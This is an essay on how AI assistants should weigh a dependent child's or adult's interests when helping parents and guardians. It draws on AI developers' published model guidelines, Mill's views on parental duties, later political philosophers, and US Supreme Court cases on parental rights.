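# Harm to children and dependents when AI assistants help parents and guardians

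## Parents who ask and children who are affected

AI assistants are general-purpose AI systems, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that answer requests and carry out tasks for a user, the person giving the instructions. Some users are parents asking about a child. Others look after an adult who cannot make some decisions alone. The child or adult for whom such a user decides is a *dependent*, and most help of this kind is good for the dependent too: a meal plan for a toddler, say, or an explanation of a prescription. Sometimes the help may harm the dependent, who is not in the conversation and may have no way of objecting. Five requests give an idea of the range:

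- A mother asks for a letter seeking a religious exemption from vaccination for her four-year-old son.
- A father who teaches his twelve-year-old daughter at home asks for a biology course that leaves out evolution.
- The parents of a six-year-old ask for a plan for spanking the child.
- A mother asks for software that will let her read her fifteen-year-old's messages in secret.
- A son asks for a letter to arrange his mother's move to a care home. She has dementia, and she has said she does not want to go there.

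None of these users appears malicious, and all of them would probably say they are looking after someone. The parents are using parental authority, the moral and legal power to make decisions for a child within limits. The son may have a similar power over some of his mother's affairs, but its extent depends on what she can still decide for herself.

### Serving the user up to the point of harm

An assistant should ordinarily help users pursue their goals unless doing so would harm third parties, meaning people whom a request affects but who give the assistant no instructions. Harm is a setback to a person's interests. Under this rule, the assistant would give a route to a user who wants to climb alone in winter, perhaps with a warning, but would refuse to help a user cut a rival's ropes.

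Much of the rule's appeal is that an assistant following it can help a monk and a poker player without ranking their lives. People have different conceptions of the good, which are their religious or secular views of what makes a life go well. Neutrality means not favouring one of these conceptions over another when deciding whom or how to help. Perfectionists think it is legitimate to act on a judgment about which lives are good. The rule suits anti-perfectionists, who deny this. It does not commit them to indifference about harm, since a neutral assistant can refuse to help with a fraud on the ground that savings are useful to people with nearly any conception of the good.

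Scale also gives assistants a reason for neutrality that human advisers mostly lack. A family solicitor with strong opinions about child-rearing influences a few dozen families. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, points out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related argument for AI that more people can understand and help shape, and against AI controlled by a few. An assistant with a settled doctrine of good parenting would be a fairly clear example of what both companies want to avoid. But scale can also be a reason against neutrality. An assistant that drafts vaccine exemption letters for whoever asks makes them easier for everyone to get, and if fewer children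 are vaccinated as a result, that is also an outsized effect on society.

Dependents strain the rule because they are absent, because they cannot consent, and because the person who normally represents them is the user.

The child's absence from the conversation is the mildest of these problems. Third parties are absent from most conversations. A landlord is not there when a tenant drafts a complaint, but will receive it and can answer it. The four-year-old will never read the exemption letter, and the software is meant to be kept secret from the fifteen-year-old. In both cases the assistant hears only one account, and the child it concerns will not reply to it.

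Consent normally helps determine which setbacks matter. A boxer's bruises wrong nobody, because the boxer agreed to the fight. A four-year-old is too young for their agreement or refusal to settle whether they should get a vaccine, and a six-year-old's protest at a spanking is weak evidence because six-year-olds also protest at harmless things like baths. But the capacity to consent comes in degrees. A twelve-year-old may well have a view about evolution. A fifteen-year-old could accept or refuse monitoring, but secret monitoring takes away that choice. The mother with dementia has already refused, but it is still unclear how much her refusal should count, given what she still understands.

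The most serious problem is that the person who speaks for a child is normally a parent. When people cannot speak for themselves, the usual remedy is to ask whoever represents them. But if a parent's request raises doubts and an assistant wants the child's side, it normally has to ask that same parent.

The idea of harm has the same circularity. Whether the exemption letter sets back the boy's interests depends on what his interests are. His mother may think that vaccination would wrong him before God and that the risk of measles matters less. A paediatrician will think the reverse. If the assistant takes its list of the boy's interests from his mother, almost nothing a sincere parent asks for counts as harm, and the rule has little effect. If the list comes from somewhere else, the assistant may have taken a side between conceptions of the good. This is less of a concern for survival and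 freedom from severe pain, which nearly every conception of the good has room for, than for learning about evolution, whose value is much more disputed.

Using an outside list of children's interests is hardly partisan when the interest is survival, but it is plainly contentious when the interest is a knowledge of evolution. People disagree about how much shared interests can decide. The dispute goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who defended liberty up to the point of harm to others but did not think it entitled parents to treat their children however they liked.

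Treating parents neutrally is also different from treating their children neutrally. An assistant that writes a biology course with evolution for one father and a course without it for another has treated the fathers alike, but their daughters get different educations that neither girl chose.

### Whose interests the developers count

Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic released the constitution on 21 January 2026 and uses it directly in training. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith use the term "principals" for those who can instruct Claude and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Third parties cannot instruct Claude, but it should still give weight to their interests and consider risks to people outside the conversation. The mother who wants the exemption letter is therefore a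 principal, while her son is a third party whose interests Claude should weigh.

It is less clear how Claude should weigh the child's interests against the parent's wishes. When a user's wishes conflict with a third party's wellbeing, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to do what is most beneficial, and in the same sentence they compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. I read these as different instructions.

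To do what is most beneficial, an assistant would have to weigh everything that matters to the child's welfare in each request. A contractor, by contrast, checks the client's plans against a public building code and otherwise builds what the client designed. Laws on vaccination, schooling and assault are something like a building code for parents, but they vary from place to place, and a lawful request can still be bad for a child.

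Askell and Carlsmith list eight factors for weighing harms, and the exemption letter shows how they can conflict. The chance that one unvaccinated boy falls seriously ill may be low, but the damage could be permanent. Sample letters are easy to find, so Claude's help may change little. The mother would submit the letter herself, and Askell and Carlsmith generally treat harm that someone else freely carries out as less serious than harm Claude does directly. They don't assign weights to the factors, which fits their general preference for judgment over fixed rules.

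Consent and vulnerability are also on the list, and they matter most for dependents, but the examples concern the user rather than the user's dependents. The consent example is a user who wants information that could harm only that user, and the vulnerability example is a vulnerable person who may be using a consumer product. Neither example shows whether a mother can consent for her son. If she can, consent reduces the weight of the harm in nearly everything a parent asks for; otherwise, the lack of consent always counts against the parent, as does the child's vulnerability.

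The constitution also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which no user can lift. The one specifically about children bars sexual abuse material, and none of the five requests involves anything close to that.

OpenAI approaches the matter by ranking instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version, from October 2025, puts root rules first, which nobody can override, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can displace. The model gathers the instructions that might apply, drops any that conflict with a higher one, and follows the rest.

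A dependent has no rank of this kind. Quoted text has no authority by default, so if the son pastes in a message from his mother refusing to move, the model does not have to treat it as an instruction to stop, though it may still be information about her. Her interests can block his request only if a rule that outranks him protects them. OpenAI has red lines against using its models for child abuse and mass surveillance, among other grave harms. But parents and critics dispute whether spanking is abuse, and a mother reading one phone is not mass surveillance.

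OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users direct the model's work within boundaries that OpenAI and developers set, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. That wording is broad enough to include a child outside the conversation, but it does not specify how much the child's circumstances weigh against the parent's instructions.

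The ranking has barely changed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's comparison of the old and new texts, found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. It also found that, in describing the purpose of root rules, OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of private information and breaches of law. On emphasis alone, that would make the root rules a little more relevant to the secret software and a little less relevant to the spanking plan.

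The new Spec also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment for that person's. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but the user decides. This works well for emails but helps much less with the biology course, because respecting the father's judgment about his own life does not settle whether to defer to his judgment about his daughter's education. The value of human agency is ambiguous in the same way. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That could apply to the father, who is choosing now, or to his daughter, because the course will shape what she can understand and choose later. OpenAI does have principles for users aged 13 to 17, introduced in *Updating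 our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), but they concern teenagers who are using ChatGPT, and the fifteen-year-old in the monitoring request is not using it.

### Whether a child falls within a parent's purview

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their "own life and purview". Their examples are a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, and a person who takes up a legal but very dangerous activity. In both cases, the consequences fall mainly on the user. A child's vaccination is not part of the mother's own life in that sense.

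However, "purview" is broader than "life". It ordinarily means the range of a person's authority, and a parent has authority over a child's bedtime, diet, schooling and medical care. The same passage gives operators a right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and those decisions routinely affect other people. It would be odd to read "purview" as covering only decisions that affect no one but the user.

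Even if a parent's purview includes the child, something must limit it. A trustee's purview includes investing the fund but not spending it on a car, because the trustee holds the power for someone else's sake. If parental authority is like that, its limits depend on what serves the child, and the assistant needs a view of the child's good after all. If parents hold the authority in their own right, the limits have to come from outside it, perhaps from the law or a threshold of harm.

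Neither the constitution's passages on autonomy and harm nor OpenAI's chain of command answers this question. The omission may be defensible, since it would be hard to write a single rule that covers both vaccine letters and care homes. But a model that receives the request still has to respond, and its response will in effect answer the question. A lawful request that may be bad for a child is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases.

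Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude can serve users' long-term wellbeing without "imposing its own notion of what is good" by drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. By that wisdom, manipulation and fostering isolation are corrosive, while honesty and support for a person's growth show care. This approach is harder to extend to children because accumulated wisdom is less consistent about child-rearing than about friendship. Both defenders and opponents of spanking can find plenty of support in it.

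People disagree about whether an assistant can protect a child without taking a view of what is good for the child. One view is that the parent speaks for the child, so the assistant should treat a parent's decision about the child much as it treats the parent's decisions about their own life. Others would apply a harm threshold, letting the parent's decision stand unless it puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. Defenders of the child's open future want the assistant to protect the child's claim to reach adulthood with important choices still available, even when the parent means well. Others hold that decisions about a child should follow what is best for that child (the best-interests standard), and that the assistant must judge this for itself.

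## Mill on what parents owe their children

Each of these views has to explain why a parent's wishes about a child should carry any weight. The quickest explanation is that a child is the parent's own affair, much as a diet or a career is. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought this explanation was a mistake. (Some scholars now count his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, as co-author of the book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy*.)

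The book's main principle is that society may compel people only to prevent harm to others. Their own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Mill restricts this principle to people whose faculties are mature, because children and young people below the legal age of adulthood need protection against their own actions as well as against injury from outside. On this view, a father may drag his six-year-old out of the road for the child's own good, but nobody may forcibly stop an adult from climbing alone in winter for the adult's own good.

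This exclusion means that children are not protected from being controlled for their own good. It leaves open who should control them and how far that control may go. In his last chapter, Mill attacks the assumption that parents inherit whatever freedom the child lacks, so that a mother is as free to decide for her child as for herself.

### Why power over a child is not liberty

Mill complains in *On Liberty* that people often grant liberty where they should withhold it, and his main example is the family. He thinks the public guards a father's control over his children more jealously than the father's freedom over his own life, as if the children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself". In his view, these "misapplied notions of liberty" keep the state from doing its duty to children. Husbands' power over wives troubles him too, but he thinks its defenders openly argue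 for power instead of appealing to liberty.

Mill does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Liberty covers conduct that concerns only the person acting, or that affects other people only with their free consent.
2. A child is another person, and is too young to give that kind of consent.
3. A parent who directs a child is therefore using power over someone else.
4. Liberty does not justify power over someone else, and the state should supervise any such power that it allows.
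5. So a parent's freedom to direct a child needs a separate justification, and it carries duties.

The age condition in the second step comes from the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill grants perfect freedom only if everyone affected is an adult of ordinary understanding. Discussing marriage, he says that a couple who have children have called "third parties" into existence and have obligations to them. That wording is close to the language used in discussing AI assistants.

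Parents can't derive authority over their children from their liberty over themselves, but they may have other grounds for it, such as what they know about the child or the value of family life.

Jeremy Bentham, an older utilitarian, had already argued for limits on parental power. He thought natural affection usually makes parents sacrifice themselves for their children, but that the law couldn't rely on it. His rule in *Principles of the Civil Code* is that the law should give no power whose use may harm the child more than it benefits the father. His example of a law that broke this rule was a Prussian one that let fathers forbid sons of any age to marry. Bentham's rule still allows a power that harms the child if it benefits the father more. Mill is stricter with fathers, because he thinks a child has a claim to certain things however much the father would gain by withholding them.

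### The duty to educate, and the wrong of having a child without prospects

Mill thinks the most important thing parents owe a child is an education that prepares the child for life, both in dealing with others and for the child's own sake. He calls it a "moral crime" against both the child and society to have a child without a fair prospect of feeding it and training its mind. If the parent fails, he thinks the state should make sure the child is educated and charge the parent for it as far as possible.

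In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argues that parents have a duty to their child because they caused it to exist. They owe it enough education and means to have a fair chance of achieving a successful life by its own efforts. People generally felt that the parent of an illegitimate child owed it enough to make its life desirable on the whole. Mill holds that no child, merely as a child, has a claim to more than this, though parents may do more and sometimes should.

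This upper limit distinguishes Mill's position from the best-interests standard. He denies that rich parents must leave their children rich, and says he would deny it even if inheriting wealth were certain to be good for them. Parents therefore don't always owe a child what is best for the child. They owe a minimum, and how much that requires depends on what counts as a "fair chance" and a "successful" life.

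The idea of a minimum also helps explain how neglect can harm a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, harming people means making them significantly worse off than they would otherwise have been, and failing to benefit them does not generally count. A father who never has his son taught to read could therefore claim to have done no harm, since the boy would be no more literate without a father. But if the father owes the boy an education, the boy is worse off than he had a right to be. In *On Liberty*, Mill applies this reasoning to a man who wastes his money and can no longer support or educate his family. Mill holds that society may punish the man for the breach of duty but not for the extravagance, and that he would be just as guilty if he had invested the family's money prudently.

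This gives a definite answer about harm, but only by assuming what the child is entitled to, and the mother and the paediatrician disagree about that.

Some of Mill's conclusions are much harsher. He thinks it is a crime against a child to create it unless it will have at least an ordinary chance of a desirable life. Several Continental countries barred couples from marrying until they could show that they could support a family. Mill says these laws were within the state's legitimate powers, though he thought their wisdom depended on local conditions. Part of his reason was that large families in an overpopulated country push down wages. Many readers today will find this repellent. Mill ends up here because he removes the decision to have children from the sphere of liberty without protecting it in any other way, so only the balance of harms and benefits limits what the state may do. A better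 theory of parental power would need to limit interference with parents as well as limiting parents themselves.

### Examining the child and fining the father

Mill wanted the state to require education but mostly not to provide it. He thought a general state education would be a "mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". Parents would choose how and where their children learned, and the government would help poor families with the fees.

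To enforce parents' duty to educate their children, Mill proposed public examinations for every child. At a set age, each child would be tested on whether they could read. If a child could not, the father (whom law and custom then held responsible) might have to pay a moderate fine, or work it off by labour if necessary, unless he had a good excuse. The child would then go to school at his expense. Children would be examined again every year on a gradually wider range of subjects, so that all of them would acquire and retain a minimum of general knowledge. Examinations beyond that minimum would be voluntary, and children who passed would earn a certificate.

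Examiners under this scheme assess what a child has learned, not how the child was taught. The father who teaches his twelve-year-old at home could continue if she passed.

Mill would limit examinations to languages, facts and "positive science" (established empirical knowledge) to stop the state from using them to control opinion. On religion, politics and other disputed subjects, examiners could ask whether a pupil knows that certain writers or churches hold an opinion and on what grounds, but not whether the opinion is true. Children would probably still grow up as Anglicans or dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), like their parents, but they would be well informed about these subjects. Mill saw no reasonable objection to examining an atheist on the evidence for Christianity, provided the atheist did not have to profess belief in it.

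Mill's proposal is an early and rather ingenious attempt to protect children without deciding what makes a good life. The state can act against a father who leaves his daughter ignorant, and it doesn't have to decide which church is right. Parents with very different beliefs could accept it. But someone still has to choose the compulsory subjects, and Easton (2017), in *An Education in Diversity*, suggests that liberals introduce a controversial view of the good as soon as they do so. This objection is weak when applied to reading, which is useful in almost any life and which many religious parents want for the sake of scripture, but it grows stronger as the range of subjects widens each year.

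Examiners would also have to sort facts from disputes. They would have met this difficulty quite soon, because Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in the same year that *On Liberty* appeared. The home-schooled girl's examiners could treat evolution as science and require her to know it, or treat it as a dispute and require her to know what biologists believe and on what evidence. Her father's plan to leave it out fails either way if the compulsory minimum covers evolution, but Mill does not say how far that minimum extends. The choice still matters in other cases, because if parents could turn a fact into a dispute simply by disputing it, they would have a good deal of control over what examiners could ask their children to accept.

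Mill says that, on disputed truths, children would be no worse off than they already were. Some parents would disagree. For parents who believe that hearing the best arguments for atheism endangers a child's soul, an examination on those arguments is a real harm, even if the child doesn't have to agree with any of them. So the scheme is neutral about what a child must profess, but not in its effects. It is hard to see how any rule could be, since a child who never hears the arguments is also more likely to end up with some beliefs than others.

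### Control in childhood and "permanent interests"

Mill's respect for adults' choices depends on society having had a great deal of control over them as children. In *On Liberty* he argues against coercing imprudent adults on the grounds that society already had "absolute power" over them throughout childhood. If many of them grow up unable to act on rational motives, he says, society has itself to blame.

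The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a way to make this consistent. It reads Mill as holding that liberties are valuable only to people who can deliberate well enough to use them, so controlling small children to develop that capacity takes away nothing they could yet use. This argument works better for the six-year-old than for the fifteen-year-old whose mother wants to read her messages. Mill identifies those he excludes by both the legal age of adulthood and the need for other people's care, and a fifteen-year-old is below the legal age but needs much less care than a small child.

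Mill's next sentences should make readers wary of the argument from immaturity. He also excludes what he calls "backward" societies, and defends despotism over "barbarians" if it aims to improve them and succeeds. Rulers find it convenient to believe that the people under them cannot yet reason for themselves, and parents can be tempted to believe the same of a teenager.

The journal article *John Stuart Mill on Freedom, Education, and Social Reform* concludes that a conflict between freedom and control is a salient feature of Mill's work, and it advises caution in drawing lessons for education from him. The conflict appears in *On Liberty*, where Mill accepts society's absolute power over the young but fears that state schooling would become a despotism over the mind. He can partly resolve it by replying that parents, schools and churches would share the power, with the state setting only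 a minimum standard. Sharing power this way gives children as a group some protection, but it does less for a girl whose father is her only teacher, since the public examination may be her only contact with an outside standard.

Another objection is that the whole book seems to rest on a view about what a good human life involves, since Mill appeals to utility "grounded on the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three accounts of happiness in his work: pleasure, the satisfaction of desire, and the exercise of higher capacities such as deliberation. It judges the last to be the most consistent reading, and so classes him as a perfectionist who "eschews neutrality about the good". His ideal is still broad, because people can exercise these capacities in many kinds of life. The encyclopedia contrasts him with later liberals who want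 the state to promote people's good only in ways consistent with every reasonable conception of it.

If that reading is right, Mill's examinations protect a child's freedom to reach their own conclusions partly because he thinks reasoning for oneself is a large part of living well. He therefore assumes from the start that parents are wrong to think it better to accept an inherited faith without weighing the alternatives. The simplest parts of his scheme do not depend on his view of living well, since someone with no view on the value of self-direction can still want every child to read. But the requirement to know the grounds of rival opinions is much harder to defend without saying that informed judgment is good for a child.

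### What follows for an assistant

Mill's principle restricts compulsion, and an assistant that declines to write a letter compels nobody, so the principle doesn't oblige it to help even with matters that concern only the user. But Mill also argues that if people may do as they like in what concerns only themselves, they must be free to seek advice about it. This is a good reason to help the winter climber choose a route. It doesn't apply to the mother's exemption letter, because the risk of measles falls on her son. In the terms of Claude's constitution, Mill puts a child within a parent's purview only in the way a fund is within a trustee's, which means the parent must decide for the child's benefit.

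So the fact that a decision is "the user's own affair" is not a reason to help when the decision is about a child, although there may be other reasons. Mill gives two for sometimes not holding people to account for conduct that affects others: they are likely to act better if left to their own discretion, or controlling them would do more damage than it prevents. Both apply to much of what parents ask. A father usually knows better than an assistant when his daughter gets tired, and parents who had to justify every question about bedtime would soon stop asking. The strength of these reasons varies with the request, since knowing her son well does very little to help a mother judge how dangerous measles is.

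Mill's argument also does not transfer the parent's authority to the assistant. He gave the job of supervision to the state, through public examinations, with moderate fines and room for excuses. An AI company that decided what millions of families could teach would come close to moulding minds in the way he feared governments would.

Mill's rule for disputed subjects suggests an answer to the father who wants biology without evolution. The assistant could offer a course that explains what biologists think and why, sets out the family's religious objections, and never asks the girl to say which side she believes. If the father refuses, Mill's argument would give the assistant grounds to think he is failing his daughter. The assistant would still have to decide whether to write the course without evolution, which might teach her a good deal of biology she would otherwise miss.

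## The view that the parent speaks for the child

Some philosophers have come close to the position Mill attacked. Marples (2014), in *Parents' Rights and Educational Provision*, quotes Robert Nozick, who described children as "part of one's substance", and Charles Fried, who thought that the right to form a child's values is an extension of the right to form one's own without interference. If they were right, a request about a child would be a request about the user's own life. But a child can catch measles when the parent doesn't, and can grow up to disagree with the parent about nearly everything.

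In a stronger version of the view, the child is a separate person with separate interests, but the parent should say what those interests are, because a four-year-old can't and nobody else is better placed to. An assistant that accepted this would treat the exemption letter much as it treats the winter climb. It would tell the mother what doctors know about measles, perhaps advise her to vaccinate, and then write the letter.

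### Reasons for deferring to parents

Parents know their children better than an assistant does. A father asking about his ten-year-old son has known him all his life, while the assistant has a few paragraphs of text. The father also lives with the result. If a new school goes badly, he will have to deal with his son's distress, and people usually take more care to avoid mistakes that will affect them. This second argument is weaker when the harm falls mostly on the child. A father who leaves evolution out of his daughter's biology course may come to regret it, but she would have to catch up at nineteen.

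Someone also has to decide for a four-year-old. If his mother doesn't, an official, a judge or a company will, and none of them knows or loves him. This is a good argument against taking decisions away from parents, but an assistant doesn't do that by declining to write a letter. The mother still decides, with less help, and the boy still has no say.

Parents also have their own interest in raising a child. The political theorist William Galston (2004), in *Freedom of Conscience*, defends "expressive liberty", a presumption that people and groups may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning and value. It resembles freedom of religion but also covers secular convictions. For many people, raising children is a large part of living by their convictions. A devout couple who had to raise their children as agnostics could still pray, but they could not fulfil much of their religious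 duty.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift start from the parent-child relationship instead of the parents' convictions. They use the term "familial relationship goods" for what parents and children gain from a relationship in which an adult both loves a child and has authority over them. Their model case, in *Family Values & Social Justice* (2007), is reading a bedtime story. Parent and child are physically close, the child has the parent's full attention, and the story gives them something to talk about later. Children need this kind of relationship to develop well. It is also good for many adults, because friends can't give them a child's spontaneous love or the responsibility of seeing someone through to adulthood.

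The adult's interest helps explain why ordinary parents can keep their children. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that biological parents have no special right to raise their offspring, and that anyone has the right if their having it is suitably in the child's best interest. On that view, a couple could lose their daughter to kinder neighbours. Brighouse and Swift (2017), in *Family Values Reconsidered*, avoid this result by holding that a good enough parent's interest defeats the child's claim to the best available parent.

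They admit that this part of their theory is perfectionist. They think they can defend the family on neutral grounds by appealing to what children need, but the claim that parenting makes adults' lives go better is a view about the good. So an assistant that deferred to parents because parenting makes their lives go better would still be judging which lives are good, though it would be judging the parent's life rather than the child's.

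Finally, a plural society needs families that differ. Galston believes that there are many real goods, which differ in kind and which nobody can rank in a single order, so no one way of life is best for everybody. In *Parents, Government, and Children*, Galston (2012) concludes that a society with deep moral and religious disagreements should give parents as much room as is feasible to choose different ways of life. In his lecture on freedom of conscience, he discusses a Pennsylvania school board that required pupils to salute the flag, which Jehovah's Witnesses regarded as idolatry. The US Supreme Court sided with the board in 1940 and reversed itself in a similar case three years later. An assistant that steered every family towards the same upbringing would be less coercive than the school board but would reach many more children.

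Galston accepts that the child's separate existence limits what parents may do. He wants a state that interferes with conscience to show that the harm is a real threat, that the conduct causes it, and that the remedy damages liberty as little as possible. But these tests don't settle what counts as harm to a child. The American Prospect's reviewer of *Liberal Pluralism* complained that Galston is often vague about what his principles mean and imply, and the complaint seems fair here.

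### What American courts presume

*Parental Rights*, a defence of strong parental rights from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that most Americans want the government to leave child-rearing alone except in cases of abuse or neglect. It concedes that the dominant view among scholars gives parents less authority. American constitutional law is fairly close to the popular view, though it has always had exceptions.

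The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parham v. J. R.* (1979) concerned children whose parents had placed them in Georgia's state mental hospitals. The children's lawyers argued that the Constitution required a formal hearing before a parent could commit a child. The Court disagreed, presuming that parents have the maturity, experience and judgment that children lack and, more importantly, that affection leads them to act in their children's best interests. It said that a child's objection does not end the parent's authority. The Court had earlier protected parents' right to choose a church school, and the justices doubted that that ruling would have been different if the children had said they preferred a public one. The justices also worried that a hearing into parents' motives would deter some parents from seeking treatment for their children.

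However, the parents in *Parham v. J. R.* could not commit a child on their own authority. They had full authority to seek care, but the head of each hospital had to examine the child and judge independently whether the child was ill and likely to benefit. One hospital turned away half the children referred to it. Even a parent with the right to decide for a child therefore has no right to everyone's cooperation, including an assistant's. In a separate opinion, Justice Brennan also rejected Georgia's argument that children committed by their parents were "voluntary patients", and so treated the parent's consent as distinct from the child's.

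The U.S. Supreme Court case *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) concerned grandparents' visits with their grandchildren. After their son died, Jenifer and Gary Troxel asked a Washington court for two weekends a month and two weeks each summer with his daughters. The girls' mother, Tommie Granville, offered one day a month. The judge ordered one weekend a month, one week in the summer, and four hours on each grandparent's birthday. He explained that he had enjoyed staying with his own grandparents as a boy and that it might work out for this family too.

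Six of the nine justices agreed that the order could not stand. Four of them reasoned that fit parents presumably act in their children's best interests, and that a court reviewing such a parent's decision must give it "special weight". They left open whether a court must always find harm to the child before overruling the parent. An assistant could easily repeat the trial judge's mistake of assuming that because time with grandparents is usually nice for children, it must be right for these two girls and their mother.

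The U.S. Supreme Court had set a limit much earlier, in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. One December evening in 1941, Betty and Prince's sons begged to go out preaching with her. She refused at first but gave in when they cried. Betty stood on a street corner holding up religious magazines priced at five cents. Massachusetts barred girls under eighteen from selling magazines in the street, and the courts fined Prince.

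The Supreme Court upheld her convictions. "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves", Justice Rutledge wrote, but they may not make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose. He also observed that parents cannot claim freedom from compulsory vaccination on religious grounds for their children any more than for themselves. That would undermine a claim that the mother has a constitutional right to the exemption, but a state could still offer one.

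Betty wanted to go, and testified that preaching was her way of worshipping God, so the state overruled both the guardian and the child. Justice Murphy dissented because nobody had shown that standing beside her aunt with magazines had done Betty any harm, and he thought only grave and immediate dangers could justify the restriction. On the facts of that evening, his argument seems stronger than the majority's. The majority confined its ruling to public preaching in the streets, and the Court has since given religious parents more say over schooling, notably in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* and *Mahmoud v. Taylor*.

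These cases bind governments, not assistants, but they illustrate how a presumption in favour of parents works in practice. The presumption is strong, and although evidence can overcome it, the child's disagreement alone does not.

### What parental authority is for

In his dissent in *Troxel*, Justice Stevens accepted that parents' decisions generally serve their children, but he warned that even a fit parent can treat a child "like a mere possession". He thought states should be free to protect children from arbitrary parental decisions that have nothing to do with the child's welfare. His point fits the reasoning in *Parham*. If the law trusts parents because affection leads them to act in the child's interest, it has much less reason to trust a parent who has some other purpose.

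Parents' ends are roughly of three kinds:

- **The child's good, as the parent sees it.** The mother who wants the exemption letter believes that she is protecting her son.
- **A shared family life.** Parents take children to church, move closer to relatives, or insist that everyone comes to dinner on Fridays.
- **Something for the parent alone.** A parent may want the child's earnings, or an advantage in a custody dispute.

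Parental authority has to cover sincere decisions about what is good for the child, including some mistaken ones. If it covered only correct decisions, whoever checked them would hold the real authority.

Shared family life gives parents a slightly different reason to decide for a child. A mother can insist that her twelve-year-old come to Friday dinner even if she knows he will get nothing out of that particular meal, because he benefits from belonging to a family that does things together and because her interest in that life counts too. But this reason only supports decisions that keep him part of that life, so it would not justify sending him to live with an aunt to make Friday dinners quieter.

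Requests that serve only the parent's own interests need some care, because parents are allowed to pursue those interests. A father may take a better-paid job with evening shifts even though his daughter will see less of him, and an assistant could help him apply. But if he keeps her out of school to work unpaid in his shop, he is using his power over her to make money for himself. None of the reasons for deferring to parents supports that, so an assistant shouldn't help him write to the school claiming she is ill.

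Most motives are mixed. A mother may want her son to act in advertisements because he loves it and because the fees would pay the rent. A reasonable test is whether she would still think it worth doing for him, or for the family, if she gained nothing from it personally.

Sorting requests by the parent's purpose is attractive for an assistant that is meant to stay neutral, because the assistant doesn't have to know what is good for the child, only whether the parent is acting on some view of it. But this test identifies only selfish parents, and misses those who are mistaken about what is good for the child. Sarah Prince would have passed it easily, and so would most parents who spank their children.

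### Why Brighouse and Swift limit control over a child's values

Adam Swift asks in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* why he may raise his own child in his religion when nobody thinks he may raise someone else's child in it.

He and Brighouse answer that parents have only the rights that a good parent-child relationship needs, which *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015) calls the minimum compatible with such a relationship. These rights still allow parents a good deal of influence. A father who hid all his enthusiasms and beliefs from his daughter would have to watch himself constantly, and they could hardly be close. Parents may also share some values deliberately, since a close relationship needs some common ground and a small child can't supply much of it. And they must teach children to treat other people justly, whatever else they believe.

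The limit comes from the child's interest in autonomy, which Brighouse and Swift understand as having the intellectual and emotional resources to judge one's values and revise them over time. Parents have a duty to help the child develop it. They will inevitably exert some pressure, because a child may expect her father to be disappointed if she dislikes cricket, even if he wouldn't mind at all. But parents should resist the temptation to use that pressure to stop a child from changing her mind. Brighouse and Swift think a parent who cuts off a child for leaving the family's religion has misunderstood what being a parent involves.

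Brighouse and Swift also distinguish showing a child one's values from trying to make the child adopt them. A mother can take her son to church because it matters to her and she wants him to know that side of her. She may hope that he will come to believe, without trying to convert him. Brighouse and Swift concede that their earlier book blurred this distinction. They now suspect that a loving relationship does not require parents to deliberately try to convert their children, though they think the question needs more work.

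Andrée-Anne Cormier, a critic of Brighouse and Swift, objects that some religious parents can only connect authentically with their children by raising them in the faith. She thinks a child might later endorse that upbringing because it made possible the close relationship the child needed to become autonomous. Brighouse and Swift imagine a grown child who accepts this explanation and then rejects Christianity. They still think something was wrong with the parents' beliefs if those beliefs made love conditional on religious teaching.

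This is a good reply to parents who teach the faith to be close to their child. But many parents teach it because they believe it is true and that their child's soul depends on it. Brighouse and Swift consider only what the parent-child relationship can justify, and they allow that other reasons might justify more, as long as the child's autonomy is protected. So their limit depends heavily on the value of autonomy. Galston doubts that children have a right to an open future, and he would give parents' convictions more influence over their children's education.

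The father who wants a biology course without evolution for his daughter can tell her what he believes, pray with her, and explain why the textbook troubles him. They can be close even if the course includes evolution, so their relationship gives him no right to leave it out. He may still think that leaving it out is good for her, and an assistant would have to answer that on other grounds.

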